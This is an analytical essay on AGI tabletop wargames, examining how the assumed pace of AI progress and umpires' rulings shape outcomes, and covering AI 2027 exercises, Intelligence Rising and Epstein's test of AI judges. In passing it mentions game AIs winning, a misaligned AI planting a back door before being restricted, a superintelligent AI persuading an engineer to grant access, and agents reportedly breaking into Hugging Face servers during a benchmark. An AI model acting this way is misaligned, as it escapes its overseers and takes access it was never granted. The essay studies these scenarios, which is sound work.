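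In the second row, the treaty takes effect in the month when superintelligence arrives, so players who propose one look naive. In the fourth row, the same treaty has 15 months to work. The two governments are the same in both rows, yet a group playing the faster game could easily conclude that AI treaties are hopeless.

A slower premise would not give players many more decisions in one sitting. With a two-year clock, eight turns of three months would already fill all four hours, leaving no time for a briefing. Players would instead gain calendar time between decisions, in which inspectors can be trained or a rival can build more chips. Lifland favours concentrating on fast takeoffs because slow ones are harder to analyse in some ways and feel less pressing, since people can deal with them later. That is a fair reason to rehearse the fast case first, but a poor one for drawing lessons about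 treaties from it alone.

An adaptation for animal advocates shows how the pace of AI progress set for an exercise can become part of its findings. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, gathered 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025 for a three-hour game with four rounds. The scenario began in January 2029, and the announcement that American labs had developed AGI came after the second round. An agreement to pause AI soon collapsed. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over its work for animal agriculture. The strike succeeded until AGI made them replaceable and the US government ordered the company to fire them.

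One participant concluded that ordinary campaigning had no time to take effect and that the window for helping animals was closing rapidly. That was true in the game because the organisers had allowed two rounds before AGI. Another result depends much less on that schedule. Campaigns in Africa against cheap chicken from an AI-run Chinese farming system had little effect on consumers, who cared about price and availability, and advocates could expect the same problem if AGI were twenty years away.

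### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa, who wrote the account of METR's game, has also played two variants of the AI Futures Project's exercise. The variants differ in which government is cautious and competent.

In a game similar to what the project calls "Plan A", the US executive was much more worried about AI, and much more capable, than Kwa expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was worried and competent, and regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected the real organisations to act, and the AIs won easily.

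Kwa's explanation is mostly about leverage. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad, and without a deal it would probably win the race while accepting some risk of an AI takeover. China would therefore accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In the first game, even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", China had nothing to offer a leading country that wasn't worried and wouldn't compromise.

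He also notes that the game starts about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought that China could have played more aggressively. Whether China lacked leverage or time would matter to a Chinese planner, because a shortage of leverage might last for years, while a shortage of time would disappear if the government started work two years earlier or if AI improved more slowly. One run of each variant is not enough to distinguish the two explanations, particularly as the AI's goals are also drawn at random. In "Optimal China" the AI sought power, within some ethical constraints, and a luckier draw might have saved the humans even if China had played the same way.

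These games also show that the forecast's pace is a default that players can override. The successful pause in the first game stopped AI progress. In the second, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then mattered more, because each month of its chip production was larger relative to what remained. Players can slow the AI by doing something drastic enough, although with nine months to go, few gentler options would work in time.

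*AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project, follows Plan A, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the post announcing the scenario, also titled *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. An exercise that began with the deal and kept to three-month turns would need about 44 turns to reach the end of the scenario.

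### Do the exercise and the forecast prop each other up?

The AI Futures Project says that about 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, which now sets the pace of AI progress in the exercise. Citing the runs that ended in superintelligence as support for the forecast would therefore be circular.

The best reply is that the pace did not come from the games. Lifland tells AXRP that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning, though they also helped to space out the milestones. The estimates in *Takeoff Forecast* likewise come from judgement and surveys, not game results. The reply holds on this narrow point, since estimates that were not drawn from the games do not depend on them for support.

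The reply also has a drawback, because the pace then depends on the forecasters' judgement, and partly on how hard a long story is to rewrite. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time of publication, and Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the dates largely stayed. The team kept a single leading company in the story for the same reason, although it could see the real race getting closer. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model did, but an organiser who downloads the story still gets the old timeline.

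The charge of circularity applies more to the behaviour in the story than to its speed. One reader objected that the misaligned AI in the more hopeful ending should have protected itself before humans restricted it, for instance by planting a back door in the company's network. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection so far. Part of the author's reply was that no player had done this in the wargames, though the players might have lacked imagination. They probably did, and what human players failed to try is weak evidence about what a much cleverer AI would do.

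Reading the forecast can also influence how players behave. Parzival asked players to spend at least ten minutes with *AI 2027* beforehand, and the Montréal organisers recommend it as background reading. Players who have just read about governments racing each other may race because they expect the game to follow the story. If organisers then count those races as evidence that the story is realistic, they are partly measuring its influence on the players.

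*AI 2040* raises a similar difficulty, since tabletop exercises informed it too. The AI Futures Project recommends carrying out Plan A and predicts the effects of doing so. A game that the humans win because the organisers gave them an unusually competent American government can help find flaws in the plan, but it cannot show that such a government is likely.

Using someone else's forecast would be a useful check on both the speed and the behaviour. The AI Futures Project has offered $2,500 for high-quality alternative scenarios, but Lifland says he was somewhat disappointed by the submissions. An organiser could also run the existing exercise with people who have never read *AI 2027* to see whether they still race.

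## Can players change the pace when they choose what AI research to fund?

In *Intelligence Rising*, players run governments and AI companies and decide each turn which AI research to do. This gives them more direct influence over the pace of AI than anyone has in a game that follows *AI 2027*.

The game grew out of a three-person role-play in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which CSER says "did not end well". Shahar Avin, one of the three, spent the next two years developing the idea with colleagues. Players in these early games chose their own roles and could attempt almost anything. Avin and colleagues asked them to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one action in ten should be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

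Players could launch research projects in the free-form version too, but the facilitator decided how fast the technology advanced. One game for three players ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, Chinese preparations for a small city on Mars, and press reports that somebody had built AGI. The sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. With another facilitator, the same players might have reached 2035 with little progress in AI.

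The designers began writing proper rules in 2019. Their first technology tree had so many branches that some players picked research at random. The online version, which they began testing in April 2020, has only two lanes. One covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels, and basic research at the top level leads to either AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services, a collection of narrower systems that together are about as capable. The designers call both "radically transformative AI".

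### One turn

The usual teams are the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Each has a budget and scores for hard, soft and cyber power. According to the game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins if one of these is three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative AI. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops a transformative AI without enough safety measures.

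Suppose Alphabet has just completed General Language Model, a first-level card in the language lane. The card gives Alphabet a fifth unit of AI talent and unlocks a product called Prompt Continuation, which would add a point to its budget. The card also unlocks Automated Propaganda, which would add a point of soft power.

The Alphabet team must assign all its talent. It puts three units on the next level of basic research, one on Prompt Continuation and one on safety, and keeps the basic research secret. It also has two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. It publicly opens a research hub in Africa to attract more talent, and secretly uses its cyber power to find out what Tencent is working on. The other teams commit to their plans without seeing Alphabet's. The facilitator then rolls six-sided dice, counting each five or six as a success, and narrates the results. The round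 takes about half an hour and covers two years of game time.

Alphabet's players have made several choices about pace: which lane to advance in, how many dice to roll, what to neglect, and whether to keep a breakthrough secret. They can also slow a rival by poaching its researchers, and a government can slow one by cutting off its chips.

The designers made the other choices when they wrote the rules. To see how much those choices matter, suppose that one success completes a level and that a team can attempt only one level each turn. (The actual requirements may differ.) A team with *n* units of talent on basic research then has a 1 − (2/3)^*n* chance of advancing each turn.

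| Units of talent on basic research | Chance of advancing each turn | Average time to complete four levels | Chance of completing them within six turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 24 years | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 11 years | 75% |
| 6 | 91% | 9 years | 99% |

Players who recruit well can bring transformative AI forward from 24 years to nine, but not below eight, because each of the four levels takes at least one two-year turn. If the designers had also counted a roll of four as a success, the team with one unit would finish in 16 years on average, even if its players did nothing differently.

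The extra talent from General Language Model also speeds up progress. Going from three dice to four raises a team's chance of advancing from 70% to about 80%, and the team keeps the extra die for the rest of the game. This is a much smaller speedup than the one from AI-accelerated research in *AI 2027*, but players accept it by picking up the card.

### What happens if nobody funds the research?

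Even if the four teams agreed to stop advancing AI, the facilitator could still introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery by someone outside the teams. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) lists independent discovery among the ways several companies come to pursue transformative AI at once. The game also represents outside start-ups as sudden shocks.

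Independent discoveries are realistic, since a treaty between two governments and two companies wouldn't bind everyone else. But they let the facilitator decide how much time a treaty gains. Players who stop all research for three turns might expect to gain six years, but they gain only about two if the facilitator announces an outside breakthrough after one turn. If they conclude from this that a halt is futile, they have learned only how often this facilitator thinks outsiders make breakthroughs.

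Players do sometimes slow AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that disruptions to the supply of chips, usually over Taiwan, slowed progress without stopping it. In some games, players paused development before reaching transformative AI, which gave them time to check its safety and often led to a better ending, though the facilitators thought this might be less realistic. In the few games with a treaty to slow down or develop the AI jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each signatory whether it would comply. Cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification, and at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheated.

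Players cannot change the last step of the technology tree, where a team that deploys a transformative AI rolls for safety. Several teams often reach this step on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 64% with two systems and 51% with three. Even when everyone has kept to a treaty and waited for a system that looks safe, the facilitator typically still rolls a die to decide the ending.

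### Why the designers made AI faster than they expected

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to come away thinking that real progress might be faster than they had expected. The shorter timeline also had a practical benefit, since it kept the geopolitical situation fairly familiar.

In their earlier paper, Avin and colleagues listed the "sped-up timeline" as a limitation of the game and gave more reasons for using it. They doubted that anyone could realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100. They thought that role-play works best for large and uncertain changes, and that fast progress makes the game more dramatic. They also argued that if transformative AI might arrive within decades, preparing the people who will have to make decisions about it is very important.

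These are good reasons to choose a fast game, but only the last bears on how fast AI is likely to advance, and it only requires that fast progress be possible. For example, a game about the politics of 2080 would be hard to run whether or not AGI arrives then.

The speed-up also affects which institutions have time to respond. The game has a US presidential election every two turns, so a six-turn game has three. If the same four levels took three times as long, there would be nine. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that AI became the decisive issue in a presidential election in only a few games, near the end. They take this as a sign that populations are slow to adapt, which may be true, but the game's electorate also had very few elections in which to respond.

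### Forty-three games and seventeen records

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. Its evidence comes from three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They discuss the bias this could introduce.

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing what had happened, but only 17 of the 43 games have one. About a quarter of the games also have a report for the client. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games to refresh their memory. Each facilitator then wrote down separately what they thought decision-makers should know, which patterns recurred, and how their own views had changed. Finally, they worked together to sort their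 answers into clusters.

This is a sensible way to collect three people's impressions, but it doesn't reliably measure how often things happened. The study's claims about "most games" are estimates from memory, supported by records of fewer than half of the games. A claim that something never happened is probably more reliable if the event would have been memorable.

It also matters where each pattern came from. Some follow almost directly from the rules, while players could easily have behaved differently in others.

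| Recurring result | What the rules contributed | What the players contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies advanced faster than governments could respond | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early | Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared |
| Global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | New AI products create "concerns" that reduce stability if nobody deals with them | The US and China made it worse by attacking each other |
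| China nationalised its AI companies more easily | US attempts can need extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or the courts | Governments chose whether to try, usually late in the game |
| Elections disrupted American strategy | An election takes place every four years, and dice help to decide it | Players decided how a new president would behave |
| The Chinese government and its tech company acted almost as one team | They start as separate teams | The players sat together and planned together without any instruction to do so |
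| No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns | A team can win by deploying a safe transformative AI | Facilitators offered the choice to delay in almost all games, and nobody took it |

The designers say plainly that they built the game to work the way the first row describes, so that row is not a finding about real governments. The limit of two policy actions every two years strengthens the effect, because a government has on average one action a year to cover AI, Taiwan and getting re-elected. Real governments are often slow, but they can take more than one action a year.

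Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were close to automating large numbers of jobs, even though the rules allowed them to look further ahead. It is hard to say whether real officials would do better, because the players had half an hour to plan for two years and few officials have to work that quickly.

The last row is the most striking result in the study. Many of the players worked in AI safety or were training to, and somebody championed safety in almost every game. Yet no team with a transformative AI ready to deploy held it back because of imminent safety concerns. (The pauses that improved some games came earlier, before anybody had built the AI.)

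The speed of the race could be part of the explanation. Suppose a team's AI has a 60% chance of being safe today and an 80% chance if the team waits one turn. If the team deploys now, the game ends and it has a 60% chance of winning. If it waits, a rival may finish first and deploy an AI with only a 60% chance of being safe. A good ending then requires both systems to be safe, which has a 48% chance. If the rival has three dice, and so a 70% chance of finishing, waiting gives a good ending about 57% of the time, which is slightly worse than deploying now. If the rival has one die, waiting gives a good ending about 69% of the time, which is clearly better.

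The numbers are invented, but they show that the same cautious player could reasonably deploy in a fast game and wait in a slow one. So the finding that nobody waited partly reflects the pace the designers chose. It is still evidence about players, because waiting must have had better odds in some of the 43 games than in others, and apparently nobody waited even in those. Another difficulty is that the session was about to end, so a player who waited would miss the climax of a four-hour game. A company would instead lose some revenue and perhaps its lead.

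### Do players leave expecting faster AI?

The designers hoped that living through fast progress in the game would change what players believed about real AI progress, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues think it did. They observed that big changes in players' beliefs were possible, that the game made it normal to discuss transformative AI, and that experiencing fast change often conveyed its speed better than abstract discussion. They also say that players tended to arrive fairly confident in their views about future progress and to leave more aware of how uncertain it is.

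A player who had expected AGI in 2090 and now thinks it could come at any time from 2030 to 2100 has become less certain about the date. A player who now expects it in 2032 has become more confident in a different date, which may have come from the game. If both say "I hadn't realised it could be so fast", a facilitator would have trouble telling which change each player had made.

The facilitators based these observations on conversations with players during and immediately after the games, and they warn readers to treat them as impressions. The players were also unusual, since in at least 25 of the 43 games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Many had presumably heard the case for rapid progress before, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a minister who had never thought about AGI would react. The facilitators' own views changed too,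 and they describe a more visceral sense of rapid progress that they sometimes find hard to reconcile with their daily lives.

Surveys could settle some of this. CSER says that the team surveys participants before and after exercises and will publish the results shortly. The 43-game study also announces a more rigorous evaluation using surveys and interviews. No results appear to have been published yet, although the designers have been running the game for long enough to have data from hundreds of people.

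Waddington, Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 141 college students either to play *Defcon*, a computer game about nuclear war, or to read an article. The two groups differed significantly on three pairs of before-and-after questions about nuclear weapons. This makes it more believable that a game can shift attitudes in a way that reading doesn't. But the experiment didn't test whether a game changes players' estimates of when a technology will arrive, or whether a fast game affects them differently from a slow one.

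The player in the animal advocates' Warsaw game who concluded that the window for helping animals was closing rapidly told Sentient Futures that the game had "updated my view". The organisers call the starting scenario "amateurly" forecast and say the game was not meant as a prediction, but at least one player seems to have treated its pace as evidence.

A better test would randomly assign groups to play either the ordinary game, with two-year turns, or the same game with five-year turns. Everyone would estimate AGI's arrival date before playing, right after, and a few months later. If the two-year groups gave earlier dates than the five-year groups, the premise would be influencing beliefs, because nothing else about the AI would have differed. If both groups only widened their ranges, players would be learning to be less certain, as the facilitators hope.

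### Education or persuasion?

The educational defence is that many people dismiss rapid AI progress without having imagined it in detail. Someone who has spent an afternoon as a president with six years to prepare for AGI can at least think about what they would need. Teachers often exaggerate for this sort of reason, and a pilot would learn little from a flight simulator in which the engines never failed. Avin and colleagues also say that they stress the sped-up timeline in every debrief, so players should leave knowing about it. The designers did not intend to convince anyone that the game's rate of progress was accurate, although they later decided that it had been surprisingly close.

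The objection is that a game can persuade people of something without giving them any evidence for it. PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's educational site, notes that senior decision-makers often rely on lessons from games they have played in, and that the results can persuade them far more than models do. It adds that organisations have been known to change a game's rules to influence the outcome. Persuasion without evidence is a problem even when the designers are honest. CSER says one purpose of its game is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and companies. A player who finds it more plausible after four hours has learned that the designers could tell a coherent story about it, but they could probably have told one about slow progress too.

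Pilots also know from experience that engines fail less often than they do in a simulator. Players of *Intelligence Rising* have no experience of AGI to correct the impression that AI progresses as fast as it does in the game, so the debrief has to correct it. The debrief would do this better if the facilitator put a number on the speed-up, for instance by telling players how many years earlier transformative AI arrives in the game than in the designers' median forecast. Players could then benefit from the practice in making decisions without treating the game's date as a prediction.

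The defence is strong when the game makes a player more willing to plan for fast AI, because planning for something requires only that it be reasonably likely. It is much weaker when the game changes the player's forecast, because the designers chose the speed partly for drama and convenience. Their fast timeline later looked accurate to them, which is a reason to respect their judgement about AI, but that doesn't make the game a good way to learn about pace, because the game would have been just as convincing if they had been wrong.

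## How much of the result does the adjudicator decide?

Even with carefully written rules, players will try things the rules do not cover, and someone on the control team has to decide whether they work. In an AGI exercise, that decision is often about the pace of AI progress. If one government sabotages another country's AI training, the adjudicator can decide that the delay lasts an afternoon or a year.

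Wargamers have disagreed for two centuries about how much freedom to give adjudicators. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes how umpires in the early wargame Kriegsspiel settled moves with tables and dice in the 1820s. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. According to *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017), judgement became more popular as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870. *Intelligence Rising* instead moved from free-form play to written rules.

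### One act of sabotage, settled five ways

Suppose the American team orders its hackers to slip corrupted data into a Chinese company's training run, hoping to ruin the new model and delay the company by three months. The team recruited an insider at the company two turns ago. Somebody rolls percentage dice and gets 55, so the sabotage works if its chance of success is 55% or higher. (The numbers are invented.)

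Under **rigid adjudication**, the rules determine the result. If the rulebook gives a covert attack on a guarded data centre a 40% chance of success and the dice roll falls short, the sabotage fails. Turnitsa (2016) notes in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* that many hobby wargames work this way and need no referee.

**Semi-rigid adjudication** starts from the same rules but lets the umpire change the result. The rulebook does not cover insiders, so the umpire raises the sabotage's chance of success to 60% and writes down why. The sabotage now succeeds on the same roll.

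Under **free adjudication**, the umpires decide from their own expertise, without needing dice. One umpire thinks that engineers watch their training runs closely, and rules that they notice the bad data within days, return to a saved copy and lose three days. Another thinks that nobody would notice until the model was finished, and rules that they lose three months.

In a **matrix game**, the players argue about whether an action should succeed. *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020), which draws on more than thirty years of running them, describes a version in which the acting team gives reasons why its action should work and the others give reasons why it should not. To support the sabotage, the Americans mention their insider, the company's haste and the difficulty of spotting a little bad data in a huge collection. The Chinese players reply that the company keeps saved copies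 and has tight security. In most recreational games, an action succeeds on a total of seven or more on two six-sided dice, and each good reason for or against it adds or subtracts one. With three good reasons for and two against, the sabotage has a 72% chance of success, so a roll of 55 on the percentage dice would succeed.

Mouat recommends **estimative probability** for high-level policy games. After the arguments, everyone privately picks a card showing a chance of success, and they all reveal their cards at once. Suppose seven people choose 10, 10, 30, 30, 30, 70 and 90%. The middle value is 30%, so the sabotage fails. The organisers should probably care more about the spread, because the people who chose 10% and the person who chose 90% must have very different ideas of how AI training works.

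The Chinese company's next model is therefore on time, three days late or three months late, even though the Americans did the same thing in every case.

### The adjudicator as the strongest player

For familiar weapons, umpires have tables of odds. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that umpires can't rely on such tables for new kinds of conflict, such as information warfare during a regional nuclear war, because hardly any have taken place. The umpires then have to work out the possible outcomes, choose one, and decide how much of it to tell each team. Their beliefs about how the world works become the rules of the game, and they often make up those rules during play.

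For this reason, he calls adjudicators the game's "dominant players". They usually know no more about the problem than the participants. He asks why, if adjudicators have better advisers, those advisers aren't playing. He also expects adjudicators to be overconfident, because organisers like to invite senior people. He cites psychological research that found older and more experienced people tend to overrate their control over events that involve luck.

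Some of this influence is deliberate. In a game that explores a particular problem, the adjudicators are supposed to choose outcomes that make the players face it. If the sponsor wants to see how officials handle a narrow Chinese lead in AI, the adjudicator has a good reason to rule that sabotage causes only a three-day delay and leaves the lead intact. That may well produce a better exercise, but nobody can then use the game as evidence that sabotage hardly slows AI down.

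The possibilities that umpires dismiss can matter as much as the ones they allow. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy's own wargames raised the possibility that American carriers would appear on its flank. Its leaders discounted this, but the carriers did appear there. Downes-Martin thinks the designers and analysts should have noticed and challenged the leaders' belief, but they failed to because the leaders were so senior. He does not claim that the wargames predicted where the carriers would appear.

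Downes-Martin argues that an adjudicator's rulings are relevant outside the game, because a well-run game recruits the best experts available as umpires or advisers, and a government would probably consult similar people in a real crisis. This overlap seems likely for AGI, where the pool of experts is small. Somebody who rules in a game that sabotage delays a project by only three days might one day give a president the same advice.

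### Ruling on the same 378 actions again

Downes-Martin's argument explains why adjudicators have so much influence, but not how much their rulings vary. Daniel Epstein, a Monash University researcher who founded a wargaming consultancy, tried to measure that variation in October 2026.

He used nine games of an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Each game had seven roles and 42 scripted actions, or 378 actions across all nine. For each action, a player states the chance of success and gives reasons for and against. The umpire turns these into a target number and a bonus or penalty. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, adjusted by the bonus or penalty, reaches the target.

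Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same and changed only the umpire. In his example, a player claims a 60% chance and rolls a 10. The rulebook sets the target at 9 and adds a bonus of 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could set its own numbers, sets the target at 12 and adds no bonus, so the action fails.

He then had Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 rule on all the actions again to see how often each AI judge's outcomes would change.

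| AI judge | Outcomes changed on a second run, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed on a second run, free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Under free judgement, about one outcome in seven changed even when the judge, the action and the roll stayed the same. Switching to the other judge raised that share by only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm the difference. Organisers might do better to agree on what the umpire may do before they debate whom to invite.

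Epstein expected a judge to vary less when the rulebook gave it a number to start from. The useful result is the size of the gap, which was 13 points for Opus and about seven for Gemini.

He also tried a panel of four AI judges from different developers and took the median of their estimates. Compared with the rulebook, the panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes. But the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. An organiser who compared only the pass rates, 72% and 74%, might reasonably think the panel and the rulebook agreed.

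Two adjudicators can pass the same share of actions and still set a different pace of AI progress. For example, an American company might try to train a much better model while China tries to sabotage the training. One adjudicator rules that the training succeeds and the sabotage fails, and another rules the opposite. Both have passed one action out of two, but only the first game has a much better American model by the next turn.

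A change in the pass rate can still affect the result. The players in Epstein's exercise gave their actions an average 58.5% chance of success, while the rulebook gave them 74%, presumably because players think of more reasons for their own actions than against them. In a game where most actions are attempts to speed up AI, a rule like this would make AI progress faster for everyone, probably without anyone intending it.

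Epstein then checked whether the changed rulings affected the exercise's conclusions. One published finding, that the next generation of AI agents took up their predecessors' work, depended on only 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. Another finding, that the actors adopted a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every judge's first run, but failed in a single game on one second run. Epstein recommends counting the rulings behind a conclusion, which anyone with a record of the game can do, before arguing about how good the judge was.

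The experiment measures how consistent the rulings are but not whether they are correct, because Epstein had no right answers to compare them with. A rulebook with a badly wrong number in it would still produce consistent rulings. His umpires were also AIs that saw less of the game than a human umpire would. Human umpires might be more consistent because they know the whole story, or less consistent because they get tired and have favourites.

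The players were scripted too, so they could not react when a ruling changed. The script also fixed what each action would achieve if it succeeded, so the judges never had to decide whether a delay would last three days or three months. In an exercise about pace, the length of a delay may well matter more than whether the action succeeds.

### How small changes add up over a game

Suppose a game has ten pivotal rulings, meaning that changing any one of them would change the ending. If each has an independent chance *p* of changing when the same umpire rules again, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

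| Pivotal rulings in the game | 3% chance of change each | 6% each | 15% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 5 | 14% | 27% | 56% |
| 10 | 26% | 46% | 80% |
| 20 | 46% | 71% | 96% |

With ten rulings, the chance is about 26% at the low end of Epstein's semi-rigid results and 80% at a rate typical of free judgement. So an umpire whose rulings seem quite consistent could still easily produce a different ending on another day. The same game could end with superintelligence arriving in 2027 or with a treaty having stopped it.

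Real rulings are unlikely to be independent. An umpire who has just read that training runs are fragile might change every ruling on sabotage at once. If rulings change together like this, but at the same average rate, it is less likely that any will change, but more will change at once when they do. The calculation also stops being exact after the first changed ruling, because the players would then act differently and the umpire would face different questions.

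Exercises with a scripted second turn mostly avoid this problem because their injects replace most of the adjudicator's rulings. This also makes their results more repeatable.

### What is harder about AGI

Mouat's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (2025) gives sources of realistic odds for umpires, such as a marksman's record, weapons trials and military history. It lists cyber, politics and morale as "unmeasurable" contests, where human nature or a lack of data matters more. Rulings on how AI affects military power are hard to base on realistic odds for the same reasons.

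Parts of the sabotage example are measurable. Engineers know how often their companies save copies of a model during training, and security teams have some idea of how long intruders go unnoticed. But if an AI that does its own research is running the training, nobody knows how quickly it would find the bad data or what it would do next. The length of the delay depends on that response, so an adjudicator who gets all the ordinary details right still has to guess how long the delay would be.

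Practice doesn't help umpires much with this because, unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, they never learn whether their rulings were right. An umpire who has ruled on thirty acts of sabotage against imaginary AIs will be better at running the game and perhaps more confident, a combination that worries Downes-Martin.

The umpires in AGI exercises have often designed the game too, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did with *Intelligence Rising*. Someone who has spent a year writing a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within nine months has presumably considered what might delay it and decided that most delays would be short. They also have a practical reason to keep delays short, because the next turn's briefing assumes a better AI. Their rulings can then make the game seem to confirm the scenario's forecast, even if that forecast did not come from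 earlier games.

Umpires also have to rule on plans whose details no human player can supply. Suppose a player says their superintelligent AI persuades an engineer at a rival company to give it access, but cannot say how. Demanding to hear the argument limits the AI to what a human can invent, but allowing the action because the AI is superintelligent leaves the umpire no obvious reason to refuse anything it tries afterwards.

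Matrix games tend to produce the stricter ruling, because a contested action is more likely to succeed if its player can give reasons that others find convincing. A rulebook could instead give the AI a fixed bonus, for example 20 percentage points on every attempt at persuasion. The bonus would also be a guess, but everyone could see its size, and the organisers could rerun the game with a different one.

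### What wargamers do about it

The easiest remedy is to write down the reasons for each ruling. *Wargame Pathologies*, which the research organisation CNA produced from discussions with the US Naval War College, examines how professional military wargames fail. One failure, in Epstein's summary, is the "hand wave", in which events break the game's rules because the umpires have lost track of their assumptions. He says CNA's remedy is to record the major assumptions behind each assessment. For the sabotage, an umpire might write, "The company saves a copy of the model every day and checks its data twice a week, so it loses three days." An engineer who reads this later can check the estimate and say how far off it is.

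Downes-Martin gives two reasons not to expect too much of such a record. People often explain their own decisions incorrectly while feeling sure the explanation is right. Explaining why something is true also tends to strengthen their belief in it, even after they see evidence against it. So a written reason is probably more useful to an outsider than to the umpire who wrote it.

A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one judge. When Epstein removed one judge at a time from his panel, only 3.8% of outcomes changed on average. But disagreement within the panel did not predict which outcomes would differ from the rulebook's. The judges could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

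Panels help less when the members think alike. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), a presentation from the British defence laboratory, warns that collecting everyone's estimates on probability cards can reinforce group-think. If seven people have all read *AI 2027* and found it convincing, their seven cards may give little more information than one. A panel for an AGI exercise should include somebody who expects AI progress to be slow.

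Organisers can also change the umpire between games. According to Epstein, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) recommends this. Changing umpires shows how much the results depend on the umpire, though it does not make any particular game fairer. If the United States won the AI race in eight of ten games under one umpire and three of ten under another, the organisers would know not to draw conclusions about American chances from either set. A project that has already run the same scenario dozens of times could change umpires at little extra cost.

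As a remedy, Downes-Martin proposes studying the umpires in the same way as the players. Every team, including the umpires, would record what it believes about the others and what it thinks they are trying to make it do. If the Chinese team writes that the control team obviously wants a war over Taiwan, the organisers should know that before they report how often wars broke out. A deterrence game at the Naval War College in 2009 used part of his design and compared the messages teams meant to send with those the others received. It did not test his main proposal, which was to study the umpires as players.

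An outside reviewer could go further and rule on the same actions again. Epstein plans to give 40 of his cases to two human wargamers who have not seen the AI judges' answers. The organiser of an AGI exercise could do the same with the ten rulings that mattered most, ideally using a reviewer who had no part in writing the scenario.

Dstl has tried to remove most of the improvisation. It found that umpires in matrix games could judge similar actions quite differently, even within one game, and that poor records made it hard to work out why things had happened. It therefore designed *Contested*, essentially a matrix game with rigid adjudication. Players choose from a long list of actions, and a booklet gives each action's chances of success and possible effects. Experts reviewed the booklet, and Dstl tested it extensively in play.

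People still need judgement to write such a booklet, but they can work without players waiting for an answer, and others can check what they write. An AGI version would be based on no better data about sabotaged training runs than an umpire has, so its main advantage would be that every group played against the same guess.

### The case for letting experts decide

Turnitsa's main argument for free adjudication is that it can handle situations the game's designers did not foresee. AGI exercises probably need this more than most games do. Instead of hacking, the American players might offer asylum to the Chinese company's chief scientist, or bribe an electricity supplier to schedule two months of maintenance. A rigid rulebook would either forbid these moves or treat them as something else.

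Downes-Martin largely agrees. He thinks rolling dice for the outcomes of novel strategic conflicts makes little sense when there are too few past cases to estimate the odds, so umpires will have to use judgement. He complains that organisers treat the umpires as impartial and then fail to examine what they did.

Mouat would consult experts more selectively, on technical matters such as whether a particular kind of hacking is possible. He cites research suggesting that role-play predicts how people respond to a conflict better than expert opinion does. In the sabotage example, an AI engineer could rule on whether the bad data would ruin the model, and the people playing the Chinese company could decide how it responds when it finds out.

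The defence is strong when the organisers want ideas. If somebody thinks of a plan that uses the electricity supplier, officials can find out how well the real data centres have protected their power, and it hardly matters whether the umpire gave the plan a 30% or 60% chance. The defence is weak when the organisers want to say how long AI progress would stop. An expert's judgement is worth more than other people's when the expert has seen similar cases, and nobody has seen a superintelligent AI recover from sabotage.

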